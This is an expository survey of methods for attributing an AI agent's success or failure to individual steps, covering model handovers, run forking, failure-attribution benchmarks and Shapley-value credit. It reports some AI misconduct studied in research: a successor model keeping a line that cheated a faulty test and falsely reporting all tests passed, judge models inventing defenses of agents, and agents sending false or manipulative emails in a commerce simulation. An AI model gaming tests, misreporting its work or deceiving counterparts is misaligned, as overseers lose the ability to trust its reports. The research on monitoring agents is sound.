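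A handover does not cleanly measure the successor's skill, because the history contains examples of how the first model worked as well as a record of what happened. Language models tend to continue text in the style in which it began, so the successor may imitate the first model's approach.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, studied this in sequences of linked tasks, such as a series of purchases that had to fit together and stay within a budget. One model handled the first quarter, half or three quarters of the sequence, and another did the rest. In one shopping example, a small model continuing its own history typed short search queries and bought the wrong item. When it continued a larger model's history instead, it wrote more detailed queries and bought the right one, although both histories recorded the same correct purchases.

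To measure such changes, the researchers counted features of the agents' behavior, such as query length or how often an agent mentioned the budget. If $v_X$ and $v_Y$ are the averages for two models working alone, and $v_{X \to Y}$ is model Y's average after it inherits X's history, the shift is

$$\frac{v_{X \to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}$$

A value of 0 means Y behaved as usual, and 1 means it behaved like X. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally checked its work and mentioned the budget more often than Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both about as rarely as the smaller model.

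Models also generally succeeded more often after inheriting a stronger model's history and less often after inheriting a weaker one's. The successor's gain had a correlation of 0.93 with the first model's advantage over it, though part of that correlation arises because both quantities subtract the successor's own score. A stronger model also leaves behind more correct work, so Choi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs in which every earlier task had the same outcome. The effects were smaller, but the pattern remained.

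This doesn't prove that the copied habits caused the changes in success, because two histories with the same outcomes can still contain different information. Cutting the first model's reasoning from the history made successors copy less but had mixed effects on success. When the 4B model took over from the 27B model, its average score fell from 28.6% to 12.5%. When the 27B model took over from the 4B model, its score rose slightly, from 23.7% to 25.3%, and a summary raised it to 29.9%.

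A strong agent's step can therefore raise a weak successor's chances by advancing the task or by showing the successor how to work, and the gain measured by forking includes both effects. A strong agent that takes over from a weak one may also perform worse than it usually does, and telling it about the switch doesn't help much. When Ganz and colleagues told Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, the share of the gap it closed rose only from 48% to 55%.

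The effect also appears in shorter histories. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) changed models only for the last turn of a conversation. On an instruction-following test, this changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points, depending on the models. Giving each first model a score for its influence and each successor a score for its susceptibility, then adding the two, accounted for about 70% of the variation.

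Withholding the history is also an imperfect solution, because it removes useful information. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, stopped coding agents partway and had successors continue from the same files. Some successors were the same model as the original agent, so their results don't reflect a difference in skill. Qwen solved 52.5% of the tasks it had started when it had the full history, and 46.4% when it didn't. The median number of actions and tool results it needed was 41 with the history and 99 without it.

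In 61 of the 181 handovers, the files already contained a working fix, and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Among the 110 that still needed completing, successors without the history solved only 14–24%, depending on the model. Analysts should first run the tests on the inherited files to find out whether a handover measures the successor's ability to complete a fix or only to preserve one.

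A model that takes over a run can also leave the earlier model's misconduct in place. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, gave leading models sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on a coding test or written a false record. The leading models passed 97% of these tasks when they worked from the start, but only 81% when they took over. In 44 of the 56 coding takeovers that failed, the cheat was still in the final code. In one of these, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer so that the program would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5, which took over, called the test a typo but kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

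### Deleting a step from a successful run

Letting another model finish a forked run shows how a step changes that model's chance of success. A test that takes less compute is to delete the step, repeat the other recorded actions and see whether the task still succeeds. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, used this test on successful runs in simulated household chores and online shopping to teach agents to avoid wasted steps.

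Deleting a step can make later ones impossible, since an agent can't put down a cup it never picked up, so the method also removes those dependent steps. It works through the run from the beginning. If the task still succeeds without a step and its dependents, the method marks them all as redundant and leaves them out of the remaining tests. Otherwise it marks the step as necessary.

A failure after a deletion doesn't prove that the step was necessary. In Wen and colleagues' example, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. The trip to the bathroom and the return are both pointless. But deleting only the return leaves the agent in the bathroom, where it can't take the clothes. Testing the steps in order solves this case, because the bathroom trip has already been deleted when the return is tested.

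The replayed actions are also fixed, whereas a live agent would have reacted to the change. An agent left in the bathroom, for example, could walk back. If the replay succeeds without the step, this run didn't need it, but a failure shows only that the recorded actions don't work without it, and a live agent might still have succeeded.

The test can't show whether a step that only gathers information was necessary. If an agent reads a file, finds the bug and fixes it, we can delete the reading and the recorded fix will still work, because the fix already contains what the agent learned. Wen and colleagues therefore don't test such steps and count them all as necessary. This makes little difference in their two environments, where most actions change something, but it would make the method much less useful for a coding agent that spends half its run reading.

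A step can also be necessary without being part of a stronger agent's edge. Every agent has to open a closed cabinet to take clothes from it, but a weak agent may do that as reliably as a strong one.

### What an analyst has to restore

To fork a run fairly, an analyst must restore everything that could affect the rest of the run. For coding tasks, *SWE-Shift* (2026) saves the history the agent has seen, the files, the state of the program that controls the agent, the available tools, the system settings and the counters for the remaining budget. It then restores this state twice. One copy continues unchanged and the other receives an update to the task, so both share any earlier luck.

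*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as forkable over $h$ steps if any fixed sequence of $h$ actions has the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original one. A tool that fails 10% of the time may still, by chance, fail in one copy and work in the other. But the environment is not forkable if the tool fails more often in the restored copy, or if a web page has changed since the first run.

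They reran each candidate task three times and kept only those that behaved consistently, which left 3,472 for training. The training method forks each run at up to four steps, tries a different action at each, and finishes the task once from each fork. Each step's credit is the original result minus the fork's result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. On average, this compares the chosen action fairly with the alternatives, but a single fork is weak evidence. If the chosen action leads to success 60% of the time and the alternative 40% of the time, the comparison favors the better action 36% of the time, favors the worse one 16% of the time, and is a tie the other 48%.

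Such noisy comparisons can still help in training, where errors average out over thousands of runs. The model trained with them solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 36.7% for a model trained for the same length of time on final results alone. For the same number of original runs, forking increased computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. To explain one particular run, an analyst needs many forks from the same step.

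The successor must also start without knowledge of what happened later. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier state during a task but keep notes on what went wrong. That helps the agent succeed, but the second attempt isn't a fair test of the original choice because the agent now knows more.

Some actions can't be undone. An analyst can restore a deleted file from a copy, but can't recall an email that somebody has read or cancel a payment that has gone through. Repeating the recorded commands to rebuild the state, as Gonuguntla did, would send the email again. An analyst can fork such runs only by replacing the outside world with a simulated version, preferably from the start.

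### When the other side is a person

If the original run involved a customer, a colleague or a rival agent, their recorded replies no longer fit once the agent writes something different. The analyst then needs a substitute for that participant, and the value of each step depends on how the substitute behaves as well as on which model continues the run.

In their conversation test, Ganz and colleagues used the simplest kind of substitute for a user, a fixed sequence of messages that stayed the same whatever the model wrote. This makes forks easy to compare, but it only suits conversations in which the user doesn't need to react.

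Wu and colleagues use a scripted teammate that can react. Language models classify each message from the model being tested, for example as agreeing, objecting or hedging, and the label determines the teammate's next prewritten line. In a check of 40 messages, people chose the same label as the classifiers 82.5% of the time. A wrong label could make two similar forks diverge, so an analyst would need control forks here too.

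One task is a negotiation over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points to the two sides together. When the other side threatened to walk away, Claude accepted a split worth 37. With a cooperative partner, leading models reached the best split in 84% of such negotiations. With a partner who applied pressure, they accepted the partner's weaker offer in 81%, although the deals averaged 95% of the best possible joint value.

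The comparison traces the concessions to the pressure as a whole, but it doesn't show how much was lost in each round. Negotiation benchmarks generally score only the final deal. With a scripted partner, an analyst could save the negotiation before and after each threat, have the same model or a stronger one finish it many times from each point, and see which reply lost the points.

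## Finding the decisive step by reading the transcript

Forking a run requires restoring the environment and doing many new runs, and reviewers often can't do either. They do have the transcript, so the easiest way to look for the decisive step is to read it or have a language model read it. Researchers call this failure attribution because nearly all of them study failed runs.

### Defining and labeling a decisive error

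*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the dataset that most later work uses. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles take turns working on a question. Of these logs, 126 come from systems assembled by an algorithm and have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps.

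Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is a decisive error if the correction turns failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the label goes to the earliest:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Which step counts as decisive depends on the policy that continues after the correction. In this definition, that policy is close to perfect, because the actions after step $t$ are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 5, notices and fixes the mistake at step 9, then adds up the wrong column at step 20 and fails. Under this definition, correcting step 5 leads to success because the later actions are corrected too, so the harmless misreading counts as the decisive error. If the original agent continued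 instead, correcting step 5 would probably change nothing, and step 20 would be decisive. The annotators had to name the agent "primarily responsible" for the failure and the step where it erred, so most would presumably have chosen step 20.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves to label them. For each log, they wrote down the responsible agent, the step and the reason, and marked the labels they were unsure of. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per log. Each expert was unsure about 17% to 26% of the labels. When they voted on one another's uncertain cases, the initial disagreement between two experts ranged from 9% to 50%.

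### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and identifies the agent and the step. In the second, it reads the log one step at a time, checks each step for an error, and stops at the first one it finds. In the third, it predicts which half of the log contains the critical mistake, then gets only that half and chooses again, until one step is left.

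The table averages the results with and without the correct answer to the question in the prompt.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

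Averaged over both kinds of log, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. On short logs, no method was more than about one percentage point better than random guessing at finding the exact step. In the Magentic-One logs, accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and all three methods almost never found the exact step in the longest group (93 to 130 steps).

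Of the three methods, reading the whole log found the exact step least often but came close to it most often. In the Magentic-One logs, it came within five steps of the label 43% of the time, compared with 34% for reading step by step and 36% for halving. Zhang and colleagues think it misses the exact step because models struggle to retrieve details from long texts. Another likely reason is that the model has to work out the step number itself, while a program keeps track of it in the other two methods, and the prompt numbers the steps from zero.

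*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It numbered each step and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines, and GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the exact step in the Magentic-One logs rose from 6% to 24%. Both times, GPT-4o read the whole log and was given the correct answer to the task. The model hadn't changed, so the first figure evidently understated how well it could recognize a mistake.

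The methods were more accurate across many runs than on single ones. All three correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often in the Magentic-One logs.

### What has improved since

Later methods mostly change how much of the log the model reads in detail. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) introduced ECHO, which gives each step a context with less detail about more distant steps. The neighboring steps appear in full, steps two or three away as key pieces of reasoning, steps four to six away as short summaries of outcomes, and the rest of the log as a list of milestones. Three copies of a model, each told to be a different kind of analyst (such as cautious or skeptical), then judge the run separately and vote, with confident votes counting for more. ECHO found the exact step 27–29% of the time. In the Magentic-One logs with the correct answer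 supplied, it came within three steps 42% of the time and within five steps 61% of the time.

*Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues) first has a model flag a few suspicious steps, then shows it the whole log again with the flags. In the best version, the model flags steps where an agent keeps repeating a command or exceeds its role, for example by ending a task that only the team's coordinator may end. Exact-step accuracy was 27.8% on the Magentic-One logs and 33.3% on the short logs, compared with at most 8.8% and 16.6% for the three original methods.

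But flagging steps at random also worked, giving 14.8% on the Magentic-One logs and 31.8% on the short ones, so nearly all of the improvement on short logs came from something other than choosing the right steps. Each flag names an agent and a step number, so the flags may have helped partly by showing the model how the steps were numbered. The figures for the original methods also match those that Zhang and colleagues published, so other differences in the set-up may have contributed.

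The highest exact-step accuracy on Who&When so far seems to be 52.7%, which Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reached in October with a method called *DeFA*. A model first links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. It then flags steps that may violate the task's requirements and follows the links to trace where each error came from and whether later steps adopted or corrected it. Finally, for each step that may plausibly have caused the failure, it judges whether a correct alternative was available at that point and whether choosing it would have led to success.

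In one log, a team had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. The web-browsing agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and the team reported five shared films at step 19. The right answer was six. The table included *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant left it out and used the film in eleventh place. Step 12 was sound and step 19 only repeated the assistant's mistake, so the method identified step 16 as the decisive step, as the human annotators had.

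Deng and colleagues also reran the three original methods with current models. The table shows the results for one of these models, GLM-5.2, on all 184 logs and on 300 runs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro.

| Method | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps | Exact step, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
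| Halving | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

A 2026 model that reads the whole log still looks barely better than chance at finding the exact step, which random guessing would find in about 14% of the 184 logs, but it comes within one step of the label 47% of the time. Because it often misses by exactly one step, it has probably found the mistake and given it the wrong number. Within three steps, DeFA's lead shrinks to about three points, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log does better than DeFA, at 72.8% compared with 69.0%. An overseer who only wants to know which stretch to examine may gain little from the more elaborate method. These totals also come mostly from logs of 10 steps or fewer, where three steps either way can cover most of the log, so they are weak evidence of accuracy in long runs.

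### How good are the labels?

Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels for 29 of the Magentic-One logs and considered 14 of them uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own plan and its own mistake. In one log with four attempts, the agents first tried to find a web page by scrolling, then by using a calendar. Choosing one attempt's mistake as the decisive one is somewhat arbitrary.

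In five of the uncertain logs, two agents shared the blame. A coordinator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, for example, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven logs, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labeled step at all. (Some logs had more than one of these problems.)

Both models scored lower when the labels were uncertain. On the 15 logs with clear labels, GPT-4o found the labeled step 44% of the time and GPT-5 53%. On the 14 with uncertain labels, GPT-4o found it 24% of the time and GPT-5 7%. The percentages are rough because there are so few logs, but GPT-5 may often have named a defensible step that didn't match the label. No judge can be expected to score near 100% on labels like these.

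According to *ReCast* (2026), the Who&When Pro dataset was built by taking successful runs, introducing an error at one step, and keeping the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, which is much better evidence than a reader's judgment. But an artificial error can leave traces that a natural one wouldn't.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces. They trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without seeing the task or any other step. Using the agent's reasoning, it found the faulty step in 100% of runs for one system, an agent for text games, and 95% for another. For the text-game agent, simply choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. This worked because the creators introduced the error through an extra instruction at one step, then resumed the run, and the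 resumed steps contained no reasoning.

Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels learned to detect the missing reasoning after the error. They scored at least 99.7%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in that reasoning. Untrained judges such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 57–59% but lost at most 9 points, so they evidently weren't using this cue. DeFA doesn't train its judge on the labels either, so its 80.3% on Who&When Pro probably doesn't come from the cue. But artificial errors may still be easier to notice than natural ones. In a third dataset, a classifier that read only the current turn found 66% of artificial errors and 20% of natural ones, whereas GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. The artificial and natural errors also came from different kinds of tasks, which may explain part of the contrast.

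A judge could also score well by always blaming the end of a run, without understanding what happened in it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an analysis in which always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time on existing test sets. Labels can fall near the end even when they aren't mistaken. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels customer-service runs by replaying them and checking the final database. If the agent failed because it never made a necessary change, there is no wrong change to correct, so the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which will usually be near the end.

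### Rerunning with the named step corrected

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment that nobody can carry out on the original Who&When logs. The logs record only the agents' messages, which isn't enough to restore a run, so the labels are predictions about what a correction would have done.

Ma and colleagues therefore collected new failures on the same tasks and some similar ones. For each attempt within a run, a model named a suspect step and rewrote the coordinator's plan or instruction at that point. The agents then continued from there three times. For 49 of the 234 suspect steps, the agents succeeded in at least two of the three reruns. For another 46, the suspicion was refuted, because the agents followed the new instruction and still made little or no progress. The agents made partial progress in 16 cases, and the other 123 were inconclusive.

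In one refuted case, a question about a train's arrival time, the model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file. The agent had already opened that file, and telling it to do so again didn't help. The inconclusive cases often had a different cause. In one, the new instruction told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added this tool and improved the handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive cases became solvable.

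Some failed runs succeed when simply repeated, and Canale and Soulis built a test that subtracts this effect. A model reads a failed run from a simulated retailer's back office, where runs average 66 steps, and names one step and an action to replace it. The program restores the state before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent finish the run, five times in all. It then does the same with the original action as a control fork. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

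The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failed runs, although none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so simply blaming the last step doesn't work here. A good score shows that the model found a place where one action could rescue the run, which may come well after the original mistake. The agents that failed were deliberately small models, so in most cases a stronger model was diagnosing a weaker one. Diagnosis would be harder for an overseer weaker than the agent.

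### The agent's fault or the task's

Before looking for the decisive step, a reviewer should check whether the agent caused the failure. A coding agent can also fail because the instructions were ambiguous, a test was unreliable or the environment was broken. *Verifying the Verifiers*, by Hu, Shukla and Huang, describes AutoTriage, a system that sorts failures into agent errors and task defects but doesn't locate the decisive step. In the fullest version, its judge runs the code and the tests and examines the error logs, besides reading.

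Hu and colleagues measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two reviewers each blame the agent for 80% of failures, they will agree 68% of the time even if they choose independently. If they agree 95% of the time, kappa is 0.84. The human annotators had a kappa of 0.929 with each other, and the best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run code, reached 0.833. People agree much more readily on whether the agent was at fault than on which step was at fault.

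Being able to run code helped some of the three models more than others. The weaker models also erred mostly in one direction, blaming the task too often and making up plausible defenses of the agent instead of finding the cause of the failure. A weak overseer who finds an agent's explanations convincing could make the same mistake, and averaging over more transcripts wouldn't remove this bias.

### Judging steps when the outcome is known

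All of these judges are told that the run failed. The original Who&When prompt tells the model to pick an agent even if none made an obvious mistake, so it always blames one. Knowing the outcome can help, but it can also make a sound decision look like an error, as seeing the opponent's cards did in poker.

Some training methods use knowledge of the outcome on purpose. Suppose that in a given situation $s$ an agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, and that among the runs that go on to succeed, it took that action with probability $h(a \mid s, \text{success})$. By Bayes' rule,

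$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{\Pr(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

The ratio on the left, called the hindsight ratio, is therefore the factor by which the action multiplied the agent's chance of success. If an agent uses a certain search query 20% of the time at some point in a run, but 60% of its successful runs from that point used it, the query tripled the chance of success. The analyst doesn't need rollouts from the middle of the run, but must know how often successful runs took the action.

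Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate this by asking the model. They put the successful outcome in the prompt and read off the probability the model now gives to each action it took. Because the denominator is hard to calculate, they replace it with the average of these hindsight probabilities over the run:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}$$

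This takes little computation, about 8% of the training time, but the replacement changes what the score measures. Suppose the average hindsight probability in a run is 0.8. A routine step, such as opening a closed drawer, had a probability of 0.95 beforehand and 0.96 in hindsight, while an unusual idea had 0.10 beforehand and 0.50 in hindsight. The true ratios of hindsight to earlier probability are about 1 and 5, so the idea mattered far more. The approximate score divides by the run's average instead, which gives the routine step 1.2 and the idea 0.6, reversing their order. Unusual ideas often distinguish a stronger agent, so an overseer should be wary of this score.

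The method still works well for training. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded at 91.4% of simulated household chores, compared with 77.6% for one trained on final results alone, and at 73.8% of tasks in the WebShop simulation, compared with 66.1%. But GiGPO, a step-level method without hindsight, reached 90.8% and 72.8%, so hindsight added little. Tan and colleagues caution that small models may give less precise scores. They did not test whether the scores identify the steps that mattered, or whether hindsight gives lucky guesses too much credit.

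Canale and Soulis come closer to testing what happens without hindsight. In a second version of their experiment, a supervisor watches a run step by step without knowing whether it will fail, and can replace one action just before the agent does something irreversible, such as issuing a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing finished runs but the worst of five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. The two tasks differ in more than hindsight, because the live supervisor could also act only at certain steps. Even so, a model's skill at explaining failures is weak evidence that it could have prevented them.

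### Steps that produced a success

A successful run has no decisive error under the Who&When definition, and none of these benchmarks identifies which steps made a run succeed. Yet an overseer of a strong agent will mostly read successful runs, and the agent's edge over a weaker one is in those runs. The hindsight ratio does apply to successful runs. In Tan and colleagues' method it applies only to them, because the method multiplies each step's ratio by the run's final reward, which is zero after a failure.

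Every run in Who&When Pro began as a success and became a failure when one step was changed. The changed step isn't necessarily where a stronger agent would gain its edge, because a deliberate error can ruin almost any step, including ones that every agent would get right. To find that edge, the replacement step would have to be what a weaker agent would have done there.

When several agents compete, a reviewer can also look for a particular kind of step, such as a misleading message, that might explain who comes out ahead. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether stronger models take advantage of weaker ones by misleading them. The study labeled 2,583 emails from 20 simulations in which language models, usually four at a time, ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. A model classified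 each email with the sender's identity hidden, and a program compared the factual claims with the simulation's records. Emails counted as misaligned if they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices.

By this measure, 12.6% of emails were misaligned, and about two thirds of those contained false claims. Stronger models were no more likely to send misaligned emails to weaker ones (the odds ratio for the difference in ability was 1.04, where 1 means no relationship). A model's ability, measured by its profits when running a business alone, also had practically no correlation with how often it sent them. An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one from the same competitor (odds ratio 1.65).

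The result is less conclusive than it sounds. It covers only 12 models, and when Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other judges, the uncertainty ranges ran from 0.40 to 2.52, so a sizable effect in either direction is still possible. On 50 emails that one of the researchers labeled by hand, the main judge caught only 57% of the misaligned ones. The study also measured who sent misleading emails to whom, but not what the senders earned from them. The labels alone therefore wouldn't show whether a stronger model that misled everyone equally often earned more from each false claim.

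## Why credit for an outcome cannot always be divided among steps

Steps can depend on each other or be redundant, so even an analyst with a perfect judge and unlimited reruns may not find a single right answer about which step was decisive. Reviewers may also disagree because they misread the transcript.

Suppose a strong agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, and their choices differ at only two steps. In one version of the task, a program has two bugs, and fixing one rarely helps while the other remains. In the other version, a data file has the wrong units, and an agent can notice this either by reading the documentation at one step or by plotting the data at a later one. The chance of success depends on where the run uses the strong agent's choices:

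| Strong agent's choice used at | Two bugs | Two chances to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| First step only | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second step only | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both steps | 0.8 | 0.8 |

We can measure what a step is worth by removing it from the strong agent's run or adding it to the weak agent's run. With the two bugs, removing either fix lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2, so each fix seems to be worth 0.6. Together they would be worth 1.2, twice the actual gain. Adding one fix to the weak agent's run changes nothing, so by that test each is worth 0. With the two chances to notice, removing either check changes nothing, and adding either one raises the chance of success by 0.6.

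The same reversal occurs in research on the internals of neural networks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes an AND gate, a component that responds only when two others are both active, and an OR gate, which responds when either is active. Disrupting the inputs one at a time reveals both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, while restoring them one at a time does the opposite. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this difference to sort connections. Those that appear only under disruption belong to AND gates, those that appear only under restoration belong to OR gates, and those that appear under both contribute additively. An analyst could sort an agent's steps the same way by running both tests.

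### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a standard way to divide a joint gain. The analyst starts from the weak agent's choices, switches to the strong agent's one step at a time, and records how much each switch adds. The credit for step $i$ is the average of what it adds over every possible order of switching:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{T!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\Big[v(\text{steps before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{steps before } i)\Big]$$

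Here $T$ is the number of steps, "before" refers to the order of switching, and $v$ is the chance of success with the strong agent's choices at the listed steps. In the example with two bugs, a fix adds 0 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so it averages 0.3. In the example with two chances to notice, a check adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which also averages 0.3.

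Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list the four axioms that only this division satisfies:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the total gain.
- **Nullity:** a step that never changes the result gets no credit.
- **Symmetry:** two steps that always make the same difference get the same credit.
- **Linearity:** if the result is a weighted sum of two scores, the credits are the same weighted sum of the credits for each score.

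In both versions of our task, efficiency and symmetry alone are enough to fix the answer at 0.3 each.

The Shapley value would also give 0.3 each to two unrelated steps that each add 0.3 regardless of the other. Yet losing one step would reduce the gain by 0.6 with the two bugs, by 0 with the two chances to notice, and by 0.3 with the unrelated steps. So although the Shapley value is a fair way to share out the gain, it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at one step.

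*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) compared Shapley values with single-step resampling on a simulated run that fails only if two steps both go wrong, with a third step that is irrelevant. The total effect to divide was 0.91. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, but the single-step effects added up to more than the total. Shah's figures imply that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Resampling the second step should therefore lower the failure rate from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. Resampling the first step also redraws the second, which should lower the rate to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Together, these effects sum to 1.61.

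To locate a single cause, Shah chooses the last step at which resampling still has a clear effect. With this rule, Shah avoids blaming an irrelevant early step that seems to matter only because resampling it also resamples a later one. But in this example, the rule would pick only the second of two equally responsible steps.

Exact Shapley values become impractical to compute as the number of steps grows. With $T$ steps, there are $2^T$ combinations of steps at which the strong agent could act, or about a million for 20 steps and $10^{30}$ for 100, and each combination needs many rollouts. Sampling some of the combinations helps. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses each sampled combination to update the estimates for all the steps at once, but its analysis of one 13-step run still used 4,096 samples. In another test, where a single wrong choice ended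 the run, the estimates became noisier as the task got longer because nearly every random combination failed.

### When later steps depend on earlier ones

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order of the steps, including orders that put a later step before an earlier one. An agent can't edit a file it never found, so a combination that includes the edit without the search may be impossible. Li and colleagues handle this by keeping a recorded action only if the agent is still in the recorded situation, and otherwise letting the agent choose again. This makes every combination possible, but "the second step" may refer to different actions in different combinations.

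A step may also receive a large value only because later steps needed something to work on. *SkillShapley* (2026), which scores the steps of reusable procedures for agents, warns of this in procedures that work like an assembly line, where removing one stage can make the whole procedure fail.

Frye and colleagues' alternative is to drop the symmetry axiom and give some orders more weight than others. If only the order in which the steps happened counts, the credit for step $t$ becomes

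$$\phi_t = v(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t) - v(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t-1)$$

This is the change in the win-probability curve at step $t$, with the weak agent as the continuation policy. Dividing the gain by these changes therefore satisfies the other three axioms. But the two bug fixes get 0 and 0.6, and the two checks get 0.6 and 0, although the steps in each pair are interchangeable. Counting only the reverse order would swap the credits within each pair.

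The earlier example of an ambitious and a simple plan shows the same thing. Along the strong agent's path, its choice of plan was worth −0.2 and its execution 0.7. Along the weak agent's path, the plan was worth 0.4 and the execution 0.1. Averaging over these two possible orders gives Shapley values of 0.1 for the plan and 0.4 for the execution.

The choice of orders can also determine whether credit looks concentrated or spread out. Frye and colleagues trained a model to detect epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, divided into 178 time steps. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit across the whole second. When the researchers used only chronological order, credit fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because the rest of the signal mostly repeated information from the earlier steps.

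*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when several agents work in parallel, only some of the steps have a fixed order. An analyst can average over only the orders that respect the known dependencies.

Even a correct figure for the value of one step includes the effects of the choices that follow it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines a simulated patient with sepsis whose treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden an AI assistant's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of that improvement came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the other 54% from the change in the patient's condition.

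### Causes that have a backup

Lawyers often use the but-for test, by which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, applies it to a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. If the fire needed both, each passes the test, like the two bug fixes. If either alone was enough, neither passes, because the forest would have burned without it. In that case, Halpern counts the lightning and the match together as the cause and each as only part of it, because preventing the fire would require changing both. Earlier versions of the definition counted each as a cause in its own right. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any such definition is the right one, only arguments that it is useful.

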